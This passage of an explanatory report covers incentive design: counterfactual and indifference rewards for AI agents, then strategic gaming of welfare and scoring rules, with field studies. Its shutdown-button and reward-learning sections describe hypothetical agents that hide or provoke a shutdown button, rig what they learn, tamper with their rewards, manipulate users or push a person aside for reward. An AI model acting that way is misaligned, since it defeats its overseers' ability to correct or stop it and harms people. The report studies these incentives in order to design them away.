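The same idea applies to the first home-care example, where the company earned 100 euros a month per point of need and spent 60 euros of it on care. Suppose the municipality instead pays for the need the client would have had under standard care, which is 4 points. The company then receives 400 euros a month whatever it does. If it neglects her until her need reaches 7, her care costs 420 euros and the company loses 20. If it helps her down to 3, it keeps 220 euros, compared with 160 if her need stays at 4. The company now earns the most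 by doing what the municipality wants, provided that it gives all the care she needs and the municipality can estimate her need under standard care without relying on the company's files.

### Keeping the wristband in control

Under the *causal counterfactual*, whether a guest gets a drink depends on the actual wristband, but the robot is not rewarded for handing out more wristbands. The method uses two unriggable events, staff checking an adult's ID and staff checking a minor's ID. At the bar, the robot earns a point for serving a guest in the first case, loses a point in the second, and gets nothing for serving a guest whose ID staff did not check.

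The robot usually cannot tell which guests staff have checked. But a guest at the bar with a wristband cannot be a minor whom staff checked, because staff would have removed the wristband. Serving this guest either earns a point or has no effect on the score, so the robot serves. Serving a guest without a wristband either loses a point or has no effect, so the robot refuses.

At the door, a wristband cannot change whether a guest is a minor or make a staff check more likely. The table shows the total points for the 300 guests who look under 18, assuming the robot acts optimally at the bar.

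| Reward used | Give all 300 a wristband | Give none of them a wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 296 | 0 |
| Policy counterfactual | −2 | 0 |
| Causal counterfactual | −1 | 0 |

The method needs a source of information, here the random check, that the robot cannot influence or see in advance. If the robot could read the list of checked guests, it would know that serving anyone else would not affect its reward. Learning by trial and error would also probably be slow, because only about one guest in a hundred can produce any reward at the bar.

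A related technique, *effective disbelief*, makes an agent act as if some unriggable event could never happen. The designer gives it a fixed reward whenever the event occurs, so only the other cases affect its choices. Someone whose bets are void if a coin lands heads can bet as if it will land tails. If the robot's reward depends only on guests whom staff check, it behaves as if staff check everyone.

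### Cancelling the gain at the changeover

*Corrective rewards* are for an agent that has one goal now and another later. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a one-off payment:

C = expected value under the old reward − expected value under the new reward.

The first term adds the reward the agent could still have earned under the old goal, and the second subtracts the reward it expects to earn under the new one. If the robot has given everyone a wristband, it expects to earn 597 points at the bar, and the correction deducts 597. If it has gone by looks, it expects 300 and loses 300. Only the points at the door still differ. The robot gets −3 for giving everyone a wristband and −2 for going by looks, so it goes by looks. Once at the bar, it can no longer change the correction and serves everyone who has a wristband.

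The calculation has to use the agent's own estimates. If the designer deducted 500 points when the robot expected 597, the robot would still expect to gain from the extra wristbands. The correction also removes any reason for the agent to prepare for the new goal, even in ways the designer would welcome. The agent has no reason to protect the correction, because deleting it would not change its expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest deducting slightly less than the full amount, which would make the correction more stable and would probably still produce the intended behaviour.

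### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent may also have to learn its reward from people, because its designer cannot write down a good one. If the agent earns rewards while it is still learning, it can gain by influencing what people tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to follow. The child will earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because success as a banker is easier.

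If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its own reward by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. Even if the child loses a point by asking the mother, it still asks her, because its total is then 9 instead of 1. Yet that point is a pure loss whether the child is going to be a banker or a doctor.

A learning process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the reward that the agent will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward and the agent can only discover them. For example, a child might ask one parent which career to pursue. If both parents will give the same answer but the child does not know what it is, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent independently has a 50 per cent chance of saying "banker", the process is unriggable,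 because the chance is the same whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the result, though, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on which one the child asks.

A chess example shows why that difference matters. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent earns a point if its colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other colour wins. With or without the swap, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

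The researchers also trained programs in a small grid where each step subtracted 0.1 points. A program could visit either parent to ask about a career, then collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. If it asked neither parent, its reward was the average of the two careers' rewards. For comparison, they trained a second program whose reward depended on what it would have learned by going straight to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

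| What the parents would say | What the ordinary program did | Its score on its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

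In the second row, the ordinary program avoided asking because an answer would have lowered its reward. The counterfactual program had no such motive, since not asking could not change what the mother would have said. Similarly, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its reward is instead what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

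### A button that switches the agent off

Designers may also want a reward to depend on a command to stop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent with a shutdown button in *Corrigibility*. They want a reward under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its ordinary job.

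Suppose the job is worth 10 points if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the chance of a press is 20 per cent. The agent could hide the button, which would reduce the job's value to 9 points and the chance of a press to zero. It could also alarm the staff, which would reduce the job's value to 9 points but raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. The best choice depends on how many points the agent gets for shutting down.

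| Points for shutting down | Work normally | Hide the button | Alarm the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent resists being shut down, and if it is too high, the agent provokes people into pressing the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues warn that in the second case the agent might cause harm on purpose so that people stop it. People are meant to press the button when something has gone wrong, so an agent that gets more reward when they press it has a reason to make something go wrong. The neglectful home-care company had the same reason to make its client worse.

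A fixed payment of 10 works only as long as the job is worth 10, and that value may change with everything the agent does. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction that adjusts after each action a:

f(a) = expected job reward if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown reward if somebody does.

When someone presses the button, the agent receives f(a) on top of the shutdown reward. Its expected total is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any job reward just to change the chance of a press.

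But the correction creates a new way to cheat. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the toss. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected job reward "if nobody presses the button" is 10. The correction gives the agent that amount after tails too, raising its expected total from 5 points to 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual and effective disbelief rule this out by requiring unriggable events, and here the agent controls when the button is pressed.

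The correction also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. If the agent is writing software for construction machinery, for example, it has to put in a little extra effort to make the machines obey the button. It will skip that effort, however low the shutdown reward is when machines keep running, because the correction makes up for the loss. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* includes preserving the switch in its definition of the goal, so the correction doesn't meet that definition.

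The agent may still have an incentive to press or disable the button if its ordinary job separately rewards doing so. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the correction does not stop a car-making agent from disabling the button if that happens to produce more cars. The paper suggests building the button so that interfering with it takes resources the agent could have used to make cars. The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that is compensated only with the reward it expected when it reached the button's location. This agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

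*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a rival approach and makes the agent uncertain about its own reward. An agent that accounts for possible errors in its estimate of the reward has a reason to let a person switch it off. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty helps only if the designers have correctly defined what the agent is uncertain about. An agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but is uncertain what produces it, may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

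*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the opposite approach, which is to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. It argues that this would provide trip wires for dangerous capabilities, and that designers can overcome the problem of such a system manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button. By early 2026, researchers were still using the five conditions from 2015 as a test, and indifference methods still met only some of them.

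### Drawing the incentives

A *causal influence diagram* represents an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and all other variables as circles, with arrows showing which affect which. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to find which variables an agent might gain by controlling. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward.

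For the original wristband robot, one such chain is

robot gives a wristband → guest has a wristband → reward at the bar.

Under the policy counterfactual, the guest's age replaces the wristband as the condition for the reward. No arrow leads from the robot's decision to the guest's age, so the robot has no incentive to control the age. The diagram can only rule out incentives. Even if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, there may be no incentive to control that variable, because the influence may be too weak to matter or the reward may be the same for every value of the variable.

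Everitt and colleagues apply the method to *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent may change the reward function itself (the criterion, in this report's terms) or falsify the record by feeding the function misleading observations. They distinguish both from gaming a badly chosen reward function. If the function highly rewards a harmful state, an agent can bring about that state without tampering, as the home-care company does when it neglects its client.

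The distinction between tampering and inducing a state is less clear when the reward depends on somebody's reaction. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering if a social media program changes users' emotions to get more likes. By that standard, a chatbot that makes users easier to please, as in the user-feedback experiments described earlier, would be doing both.

In their main example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, but the robot can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds. A counterfactual agent predicts what the function would have been if it had gone straight to the user, and collects diamonds.

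However, the counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. It may still gain from learning what the user would have wanted, and so might question the user forcefully. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that judges future results by its current reward function and ignores how later changes to that function will affect its behaviour. This agent neither seeks nor resists corrections, but it cannot plan for them.

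### Leaving one route to the reward out of the calculation

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the approach to things a designer wants an agent to leave alone. They call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

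To score an action, the designer predicts how the delicate part of the state would have developed after a default action, then calculates the reward as if it had developed that way. In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river to earn the 10 points.

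If the person's position is marked as delicate, the calculation treats him as staying on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing him therefore gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If he has already fallen into the river by accident, the calculation starts with him there, and the agent takes the short path. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but only because the designer foresaw the push.

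Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service described earlier, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. They marked readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Readers' interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The earlier remedy of moving programs between groups of readers slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

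Some change remained under every method, and even random recommendations altered readers' interests. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen for other reasons are unlikely to damage it. For example, an agent might recommend the articles a reader already finds most interesting, and those articles might radicalise him. The agent would then systematically change his beliefs even though it gained nothing from the change. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove.

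### Choosing the default and losing good influence

The choice of default policy can determine what counts as correct. In the experiment with the two parents, the father's answer would have been the right one if the default policy had gone to him instead. The designer must also choose a default for the stepwise inaction baseline, and "doing nothing" can be a bad one for a moving car. In the news service, Farquhar and colleagues tried random recommendations, an assumed pattern of change and readers' original interests as defaults. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, but this may not hold where the defaults lead to very different results.

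These methods also need a causal model. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows exactly how its world works. Farquhar and colleagues' method requires knowing which variables influence which others, and for effects over several steps, it also requires values that experiments alone cannot supply. A designer can get these values from a simulator by rerunning it with a different action and the same chance events. Nobody can rerun events this way for a frail client or a voter, so outside a simulator the values depend on further assumptions.

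Making an agent indifferent to a state can remove its incentive to improve that state as well as its incentive to worsen it. Suppose a program plans visits for the home-care company and its designer marks the client's need as delicate. The program no longer gains by cancelling her walks or by improving her health, because the calculation ignores any saving from her lower need. The payment based on standard care avoided this problem because the company still paid for her actual care, so it still saved money if she needed less.

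An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the event from other people. If an adult passes a spare wristband to a younger friend, the wristband robot gains nothing by stopping them. It also gains nothing by helping staff find mistakes it didn't make. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that further research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

That hope conflicts with the requirement that events or learning processes be unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues observe that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To make the process unriggable, designers have to specify much of it rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they get this wrong, they may also have made the process harder to correct.

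## Scoring rules that allow for manipulation

Unlike designers who use indifference methods to rewrite an agent's reward, a welfare office cannot change what its applicants want, but it can predict how they will respond to a scoring rule and choose the rule accordingly. *Strategic classification* is the study of scoring rules whose subjects spend effort or money to change their features in response to the rule.

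Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. The Contestant knows the rule and can change a person's features from x to y before the Jury sees them, choosing y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y).

Here f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing features from x to y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person who would be rejected changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. The Jury aims to give as many people as possible the result they deserved based on their original features.

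For example, children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents could then fill the attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this *gaming*, although nobody has lied. The parents have induced the state that the school rewards without changing the child's ability, which the school is trying to select for.

### What a higher threshold costs honest applicants

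Suppose a municipality gives 300 euros to anyone with a need score of at least 6. Each point of exaggeration costs an applicant the equivalent of 125 euros in time, advice and the risk of discovery. Applicants therefore gain from adding two points, which costs 250 euros, but not from adding three, which costs 375. The municipality can raise the threshold to 8 and expect only people with a true need of 6 or more to reach it.

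| True need | What the applicant keeps, threshold 6 | What the applicant keeps, threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 euros, after adding 2 points | 0 |
| 5 | 175 euros, after adding 1 point | 0 |
| 6 | 300 euros | 50 euros, after adding 2 points |
| 7 | 300 euros | 175 euros, after adding 1 point |
| 8 | 300 euros | 300 euros |

With 100 people at each level, the lower threshold leads to 200 undeserved grants and the higher one to none. Applicants spend 37,500 euros on exaggeration in either case, but the people who pay it under the lower threshold should not get the grant, while those who pay it under the higher one should.

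This assumes that everyone exaggerates when it would get them a grant. If a fifth of the applicants at each level never exaggerate, the lower threshold produces 160 undeserved grants. With the higher threshold, the municipality makes fewer mistakes, but they all hurt people in need, because no one gets an undeserved grant and 40 honest people with a need of 6 or 7 get nothing.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies *social burden*, the expense that a more accurate rule imposes on the people it is supposed to accept. This burden differs between people. An applicant with nobody to help with the forms might have to spend 320 euros to add a point, so with a true need of 7 she would not apply. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) gives a way to train a rule that trades some accuracy for better social outcomes.

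When a score adds up several features, one formula gives the new threshold. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, derive it for costs that rise in proportion to each change:

new threshold = old threshold + B × the largest value of (w ÷ a).

B is the benefit of acceptance, w is a feature's weight in the score and a is the cost of raising that feature by one unit. In the example, 300 × 1/125 = 2.4, so faking at most two whole points is worth the cost. If the municipality adds a question on which a point costs 90 euros to fake, faking three points becomes worthwhile, and the threshold has to rise to 9 for everybody, including people who answer that question truthfully.

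Hardt and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best rule efficiently when each set of features has a value and the cost of a change is the difference between two values. The Jury then only has to rank people by value and find the best cut-off. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no fast method and doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the overall best rule as intractable to find. But in a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough model of the spammers' costs.

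### Separating gaming from improvement

Students who revise for an exam also change their features in response to a scoring rule, and most people would be glad of it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish this from gaming by asking what the change does to the quality Y that the designer cares about:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to rule f − average Y before.

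If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their example is a company that prefers software engineers who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more in response become better engineers if the work itself builds skill, but not if good engineers simply tend to do more of it. The company's records could show the same correlation in both cases, so the company cannot tell from them which kind of incentive it is creating.

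Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a program could find a rule with I(f) above zero whenever one exists and report failure otherwise. Somebody might know that punctuality and productivity are directly linked, but not which affects which. They could name productivity as the quality to improve and make punctuality the only feature that people can change. If the program finds a rule, punctuality must affect productivity, and if it reports failure, productivity must affect punctuality. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the direction of every causal link, which observational records cannot do in general. Any method that reliably encourages improvement therefore needs causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment.

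The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect by changing its cause in the right way. It does not imply that good incentives are impossible. Miller and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to getting the causal knowledge, apart from the known limits on what can be learned about causes from observational data.

*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) shows that a score can encourage improvement even when it rewards a feature that is an effect of the desired quality and not a cause. For example, a letter of recommendation does not make a student a better researcher, but she can get a better letter either by learning more mathematics, which does improve her research, or by flattering the referee. Suppose an hour of mathematics improves the letter twice as much as an hour of flattery, and the strain of each activity grows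 with the square of the hours she spends on it. She then spends twice as long on mathematics as on flattery. A university that rewards good letters therefore gets better researchers, although it also encourages some flattery.

Yan and colleagues also show that a designer can discover causes by publishing a series of rules and observing how people respond. Under some assumptions about costs, this takes one round per variable.

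### When the desired quality is replaced by need

In most of this research, Y is desirable, such as skill or the ability to repay a loan, but a need score measures something that people would rather have less of. If Y is a home-care client's need and the company neglects her until her need rises from 4 to 7, I(f) is 3, so the neglect counts as improvement.

The advice to reward causes becomes dangerous when the score measures need. Lack of exercise contributes to frailty, so a municipality that pays more for clients who rarely go for walks gives the company a reason to cancel their walks, which makes those clients needier. If the municipality instead paid more for clients with a wheelchair in the hall, which is only a sign of need, the company might buy wheelchairs for clients who can walk. That gaming would waste public money, but it could do less harm because the clients would keep their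 strength.

Using signs of need can also be unsafe. If a nurse tests a client's grip with a device that is hard to fool, the company's cheapest way to get a weak reading might be to let the client become weak. This reverses the recommendation letter case, because the company changes the sign by changing the client's actual condition. A designer therefore has to ask how the company could change each feature and what that would do to the client. The rounds of experiment that Yan and colleagues propose would answer this, but with a need score, some clients would get worse in the process.

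In earlier models, a change in features usually left a person's true quality unchanged, or the designer had to say in advance which changes were real. Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a person who moves to features x′ acquires the same chance of being qualified as people who had x′ from the start. They judge a decision by whether the person is qualified after the change. For a single feature, the best threshold lies between the one for people who don't respond to the rule and the one for people who only exaggerate. In the example above, it would be somewhere from 6 to 8, because some of those who raise their score are now qualified.

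They avoid sorting features into causes and signs, but only by assuming that the old relationship between features and quality still holds after people change their features. Under that assumption, filling an attic with unread books would make a child more able. Shrivastava and colleagues defend this assumption for features that represent real skills or credentials. They tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet of how real applicants would respond.

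The model also assumes that a response to the rule can only raise a person's chance of being qualified. If "qualified" means "in need", giving the grant to a neglected client who really reaches the threshold counts as a correct decision. A municipality that used the method unchanged would tend to set a lower threshold because some of the need its rule created was real. To avoid this, it would have to add a penalty to the error for every point of need the rule creates.

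### Tagging people by what they cannot change

The safest feature for a need score is one that nobody can alter. The economist George Akerlof analysed this idea in his 1978 paper *The Economics of "Tagging"*. A *tag* is a recognisable characteristic, such as old age or blindness, that is common among people who need help.

Suppose a government pays every citizen a minimum income equal to a fraction α of the average income, and other public spending takes a further fraction g. A flat tax on all income has to be

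t = α + g.

With α = 0.3 and g = 0.1, the rate is 40 per cent, which leaves people with less reason to earn more. Now suppose that all poor people belong to a recognisable group that makes up a share β of the population, and that only this group receives the minimum income. The tax rate falls to

t = βα + g.

If the group is a fifth of the population, the rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 16 per cent. The government pays the poor the same amount as before and taxes everybody far less.

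A municipality could tag home-care clients by age and pay 300 euros a month for everyone over 80 and 180 euros for everyone younger. The company would gain nothing by neglecting a client, because neglect would raise the cost of her care without changing her age. But a woman of 85 with a need of 8 costs 480 euros a month, so the company loses 180 euros on her and has a reason to turn her away. It makes 180 euros on a woman of the same age with a need of 2. A man of 70 whose care also costs 480 euros after a severe stroke brings in only 180. Tagging by age is less accurate than paying by need, treats people with the same need differently, and brings back the creaming that payment by need was meant to stop.

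Akerlof acknowledged that tagging is unfair to needy people without the tag, costs money to administer, and gives people an incentive to acquire the tag. Nobody can change their date of birth, but the make-up of a household is easier to alter. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites reports from Colombia that some families borrowed and lent children to qualify for welfare.

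They also point out that a designer who uses only trusted features is in effect treating those features as impossible to change and all others as effortless to change. Most features lie in between, and a designer can still use them but give them less weight.

### Giving less weight to what people can change

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) that a designer should commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than seems right once the data have arrived, because data become less informative the more a decision depends on them.

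Suppose a welfare office pays people according to how much hardship they report. True hardship has a variance of 1. People exaggerate in proportion to the weight w that the office puts on their reports, but some are much better at it than others, so the exaggeration has a variance of 4w². It is unrelated to true hardship, and the office subtracts the average exaggeration. The average squared difference between what people get and what they should get is then

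(1 − w)² + 4w⁴.

The first term is the error from ignoring part of the real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding people who are good at exaggerating.

| Weight on reports | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from exaggeration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the office uses a weight of 0.5 and a statistician analyses the resulting reports, she will also recommend 0.5. But the office does better with 0.42, because people then exaggerate less. This makes their reports more reliable, so the statistician will recommend a weight of 0.59. If the office follows her advice, people will learn to expect it and exaggerate more. The office therefore has to commit to 0.42 in advance, even though a higher weight will look better once the reports are in.

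The office loses accuracy because some people are better at exaggerating than others. A high report may come from great hardship or from great skill at exaggerating, and Frankel and Kartik call the result "muddled" information. If everyone were equally good at exaggerating, the office could subtract the same amount from each report and lose no accuracy, although people would still waste effort on exaggeration.

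Ian Ball extends the analysis to several features in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. The most accurate score underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that it is still right on average. Ball suggests that an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, can hold the lender to these weights by passing on only the total score. The lender never sees the separate features, so it cannot go back to weighting them as the statistician would.

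Many companies instead keep their rule secret and refit it when people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues tested refitting in a simulation designed to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Repeatedly refitting it to all the data so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but it was still 1.96 after a thousand published rules. A rule that accounted from the beginning for how hard each feature was to change had an error of 1.94. Its error was 10.8 when the designer overestimated these difficulties by a factor of two and ignored the links between them, so the method depends on decent estimates.

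A lower weight also discourages real neglect. If the municipality paid the home-care company a flat sum plus 50 euros per point of need, instead of 100, the company would lose 10 euros a month on every point it created, because each point costs 60 euros in care. But it would also lose 10 euros on every point that new clients already had, which gives it a reason to prefer healthier people. A fee of exactly 60 euros would remove both incentives if care cost the same for everybody, but the company would still receive 60 euros for each point it recorded falsely, without providing any care.

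### Lotteries that make exaggeration unprofitable

With a threshold, people have a reason to exaggerate because one more point can get them the whole grant. The municipality with the 300-euro grant could replace its threshold with a lottery in which people with a score of 5 have a 40 per cent chance of getting the grant, those with 6 have an 80 per cent chance, and those with 7 or more always get it. An extra point would then be worth at most 40 per cent of 300 euros, or 120 euros, and faking it costs 125 euros, so nobody would gain by exaggerating.

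| True need | Keeps with a threshold of 8 | Expects from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 120 euros |
| 6 | 50 euros | 240 euros |
| 7 | 175 euros | 300 euros |
| 8 | 300 euros | 300 euros |

With 100 people at each level, the lottery gives 40 grants to people with a need of 5 and refuses 20 people with a need of 6. In return, applicants save the 37,500 euros they would have spent on exaggeration, and honest people no longer do worse than others.

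*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024, preliminary draft) gives a general theory of such rules. Each person can submit their *natural score* without spending anything, or spend money, effort or other resources to submit a different one. The designer sets the probability of each decision for each submitted score. A rule is *falsification-proof* if everyone does best by submitting their natural score. The best rule may still tolerate some falsification, because the designer can learn something about people from their willingness to spend resources on a higher score.

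Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study people who compete for a limited number of places. A person with true merit θ can show a signal s at a cost of η for each unit by which s exceeds θ. The designer cares both about giving places to those with the most merit and about what applicants spend. The best rule divides people into ranges of merit and treats each range in one of these ways:

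- Where nobody would gain by exaggerating, it ranks people by merit.
- Where exaggeration would be tempting, it gives people chances that rise slowly enough to remove the temptation.
- Where accurate ranking is worth the waste, it ranks people strictly and lets them exaggerate.

A scoring rule that aims for a small but positive amount of exaggeration is never the best one. If there is one place for every few applicants, as in public housing, the best rule uses a lottery for people near the cut-off. People slightly above the cut-off also benefit, because they no longer have to exaggerate to stay ahead. Li and Qiu cite a study of university admissions in Turkey in which random places for lower-scoring students reduced stress for all students. When many applicants compete for a single prize, the best rule is nearly a contest in which the highest signal wins, but a small lottery among the very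 best still saves them much wasted effort.

Björkegren and colleagues object to random rules because they think people should know how an office judges them. An applicant who loses a lottery can know the odds, but she cannot find anything in her case that explains the refusal.

In these theories, the extra signal is waste that leaves the person's merit unchanged. But in one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, doctors escalate a patient's treatment to move him up a transplant list, and the treatment is real. The lottery above would still deter induced need if making someone one point needier cost more than 120 euros. If it cost only 80, each extra point would bring a profit of up to 40 euros, and the municipality would have to limit the steps to about 26 percentage points. A designer should therefore base the steps on the cheapest way to raise the score, whether that means faking need or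 causing it. A municipality that makes lying more expensive through audits might then use steeper steps, which would make real neglect profitable again. The designer should also count only the costs that fall on whoever makes the decision, which excludes the suffering of a client neglected by a company.

### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Governments that can't observe incomes often estimate poverty from things like housing, appliances and family size, a method called a *proxy-means test*. These tests provide some of the best evidence on whether people fake a bad state or bring it about.

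Colombia introduced a poverty score called Sisbén in the 1990s. It ran from 0 to 100, and many programmes accepted urban households with scores up to 47. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover counted the households at each score over time. Without manipulation, the number of households should change smoothly from 47 to 48. It did at first, but a sharp drop appeared at the threshold at about the time local officials received the scoring formula. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

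Real changes in poverty cannot easily explain a drop at precisely that score and time. The drop was also larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that officials altered scores to win votes. A count of scores cannot show how each household came to be below the line. Besides the stories of borrowed children, Björkegren and colleagues mention anecdotes of people who hid or moved their possessions. The count also cannot reveal manipulation far from the threshold. The timing supports Hardt and colleagues' warning that secrecy is not a robust defence, since the formula stopped protecting the programme once it reached people with a reason to exploit it.

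In *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues could distinguish false answers about what people owned from real changes in ownership. They used a census of 25 million households that the Indonesian government conducted to decide who would get aid. The census included new questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards only in randomly chosen provinces, where people could infer that owning these things might count against them.

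In a separate survey six months later, households in the provinces with the new questions reported 16 per cent fewer televisions, though the difference later faded. The researchers found no change in actual television sales or SIM card ownership. People seem to have hidden televisions from the interviewer but kept buying them.

Because the government assigned the questions at random, this is strong evidence that the households falsified records and did not make themselves poorer in any way the study could detect. But the evidence covers only two possessions, and households did not know how much a television would count. A household that gave one up would itself have borne a certain loss for aid it might not receive. A home-care company that neglects a client or a hospital that inserts a pump leaves much of the harm to somebody else, so the Indonesian result is weak evidence about what such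 companies and hospitals would do.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a manipulation-proof score on 1,557 adults with smartphones in and around Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already used phone records to decide who could borrow, and borrowers had learned which habits raised their loan limits. The researchers could not legally offer loans, so they built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on characteristics inferred from that use.

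The researchers first observed normal phone use and asked participants about themselves. In later weeks they randomly offered small payments for changing one habit, for instance 3 shillings for every text message sent, up to 250 shillings. The responses showed how easy each habit was to change. Each extra US cent per text produced about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours raised that number by only 0.5. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. The tenth of participants who could change their habits most easily found it at least 2.5 times easier than the tenth who found it hardest.

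The researchers then built ordinary rules, which used whatever best predicted a trait in the original data, and robust rules, which also took into account how easily people could change each habit. The robust rule for income kept most of the weight on outgoing calls but reduced the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 cents each. Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. They chose at random which rule applied and whether people could see it.

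The table gives the typical error in dollars for three traits together: income, score on an intelligence test and overall phone activity.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for a high score | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, with the rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, with the rule visible | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When people could see the rule, the robust version was 13 per cent more accurate than the ordinary one. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a visible robust one raised the error by only 8 per cent, so an office could explain its decisions with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

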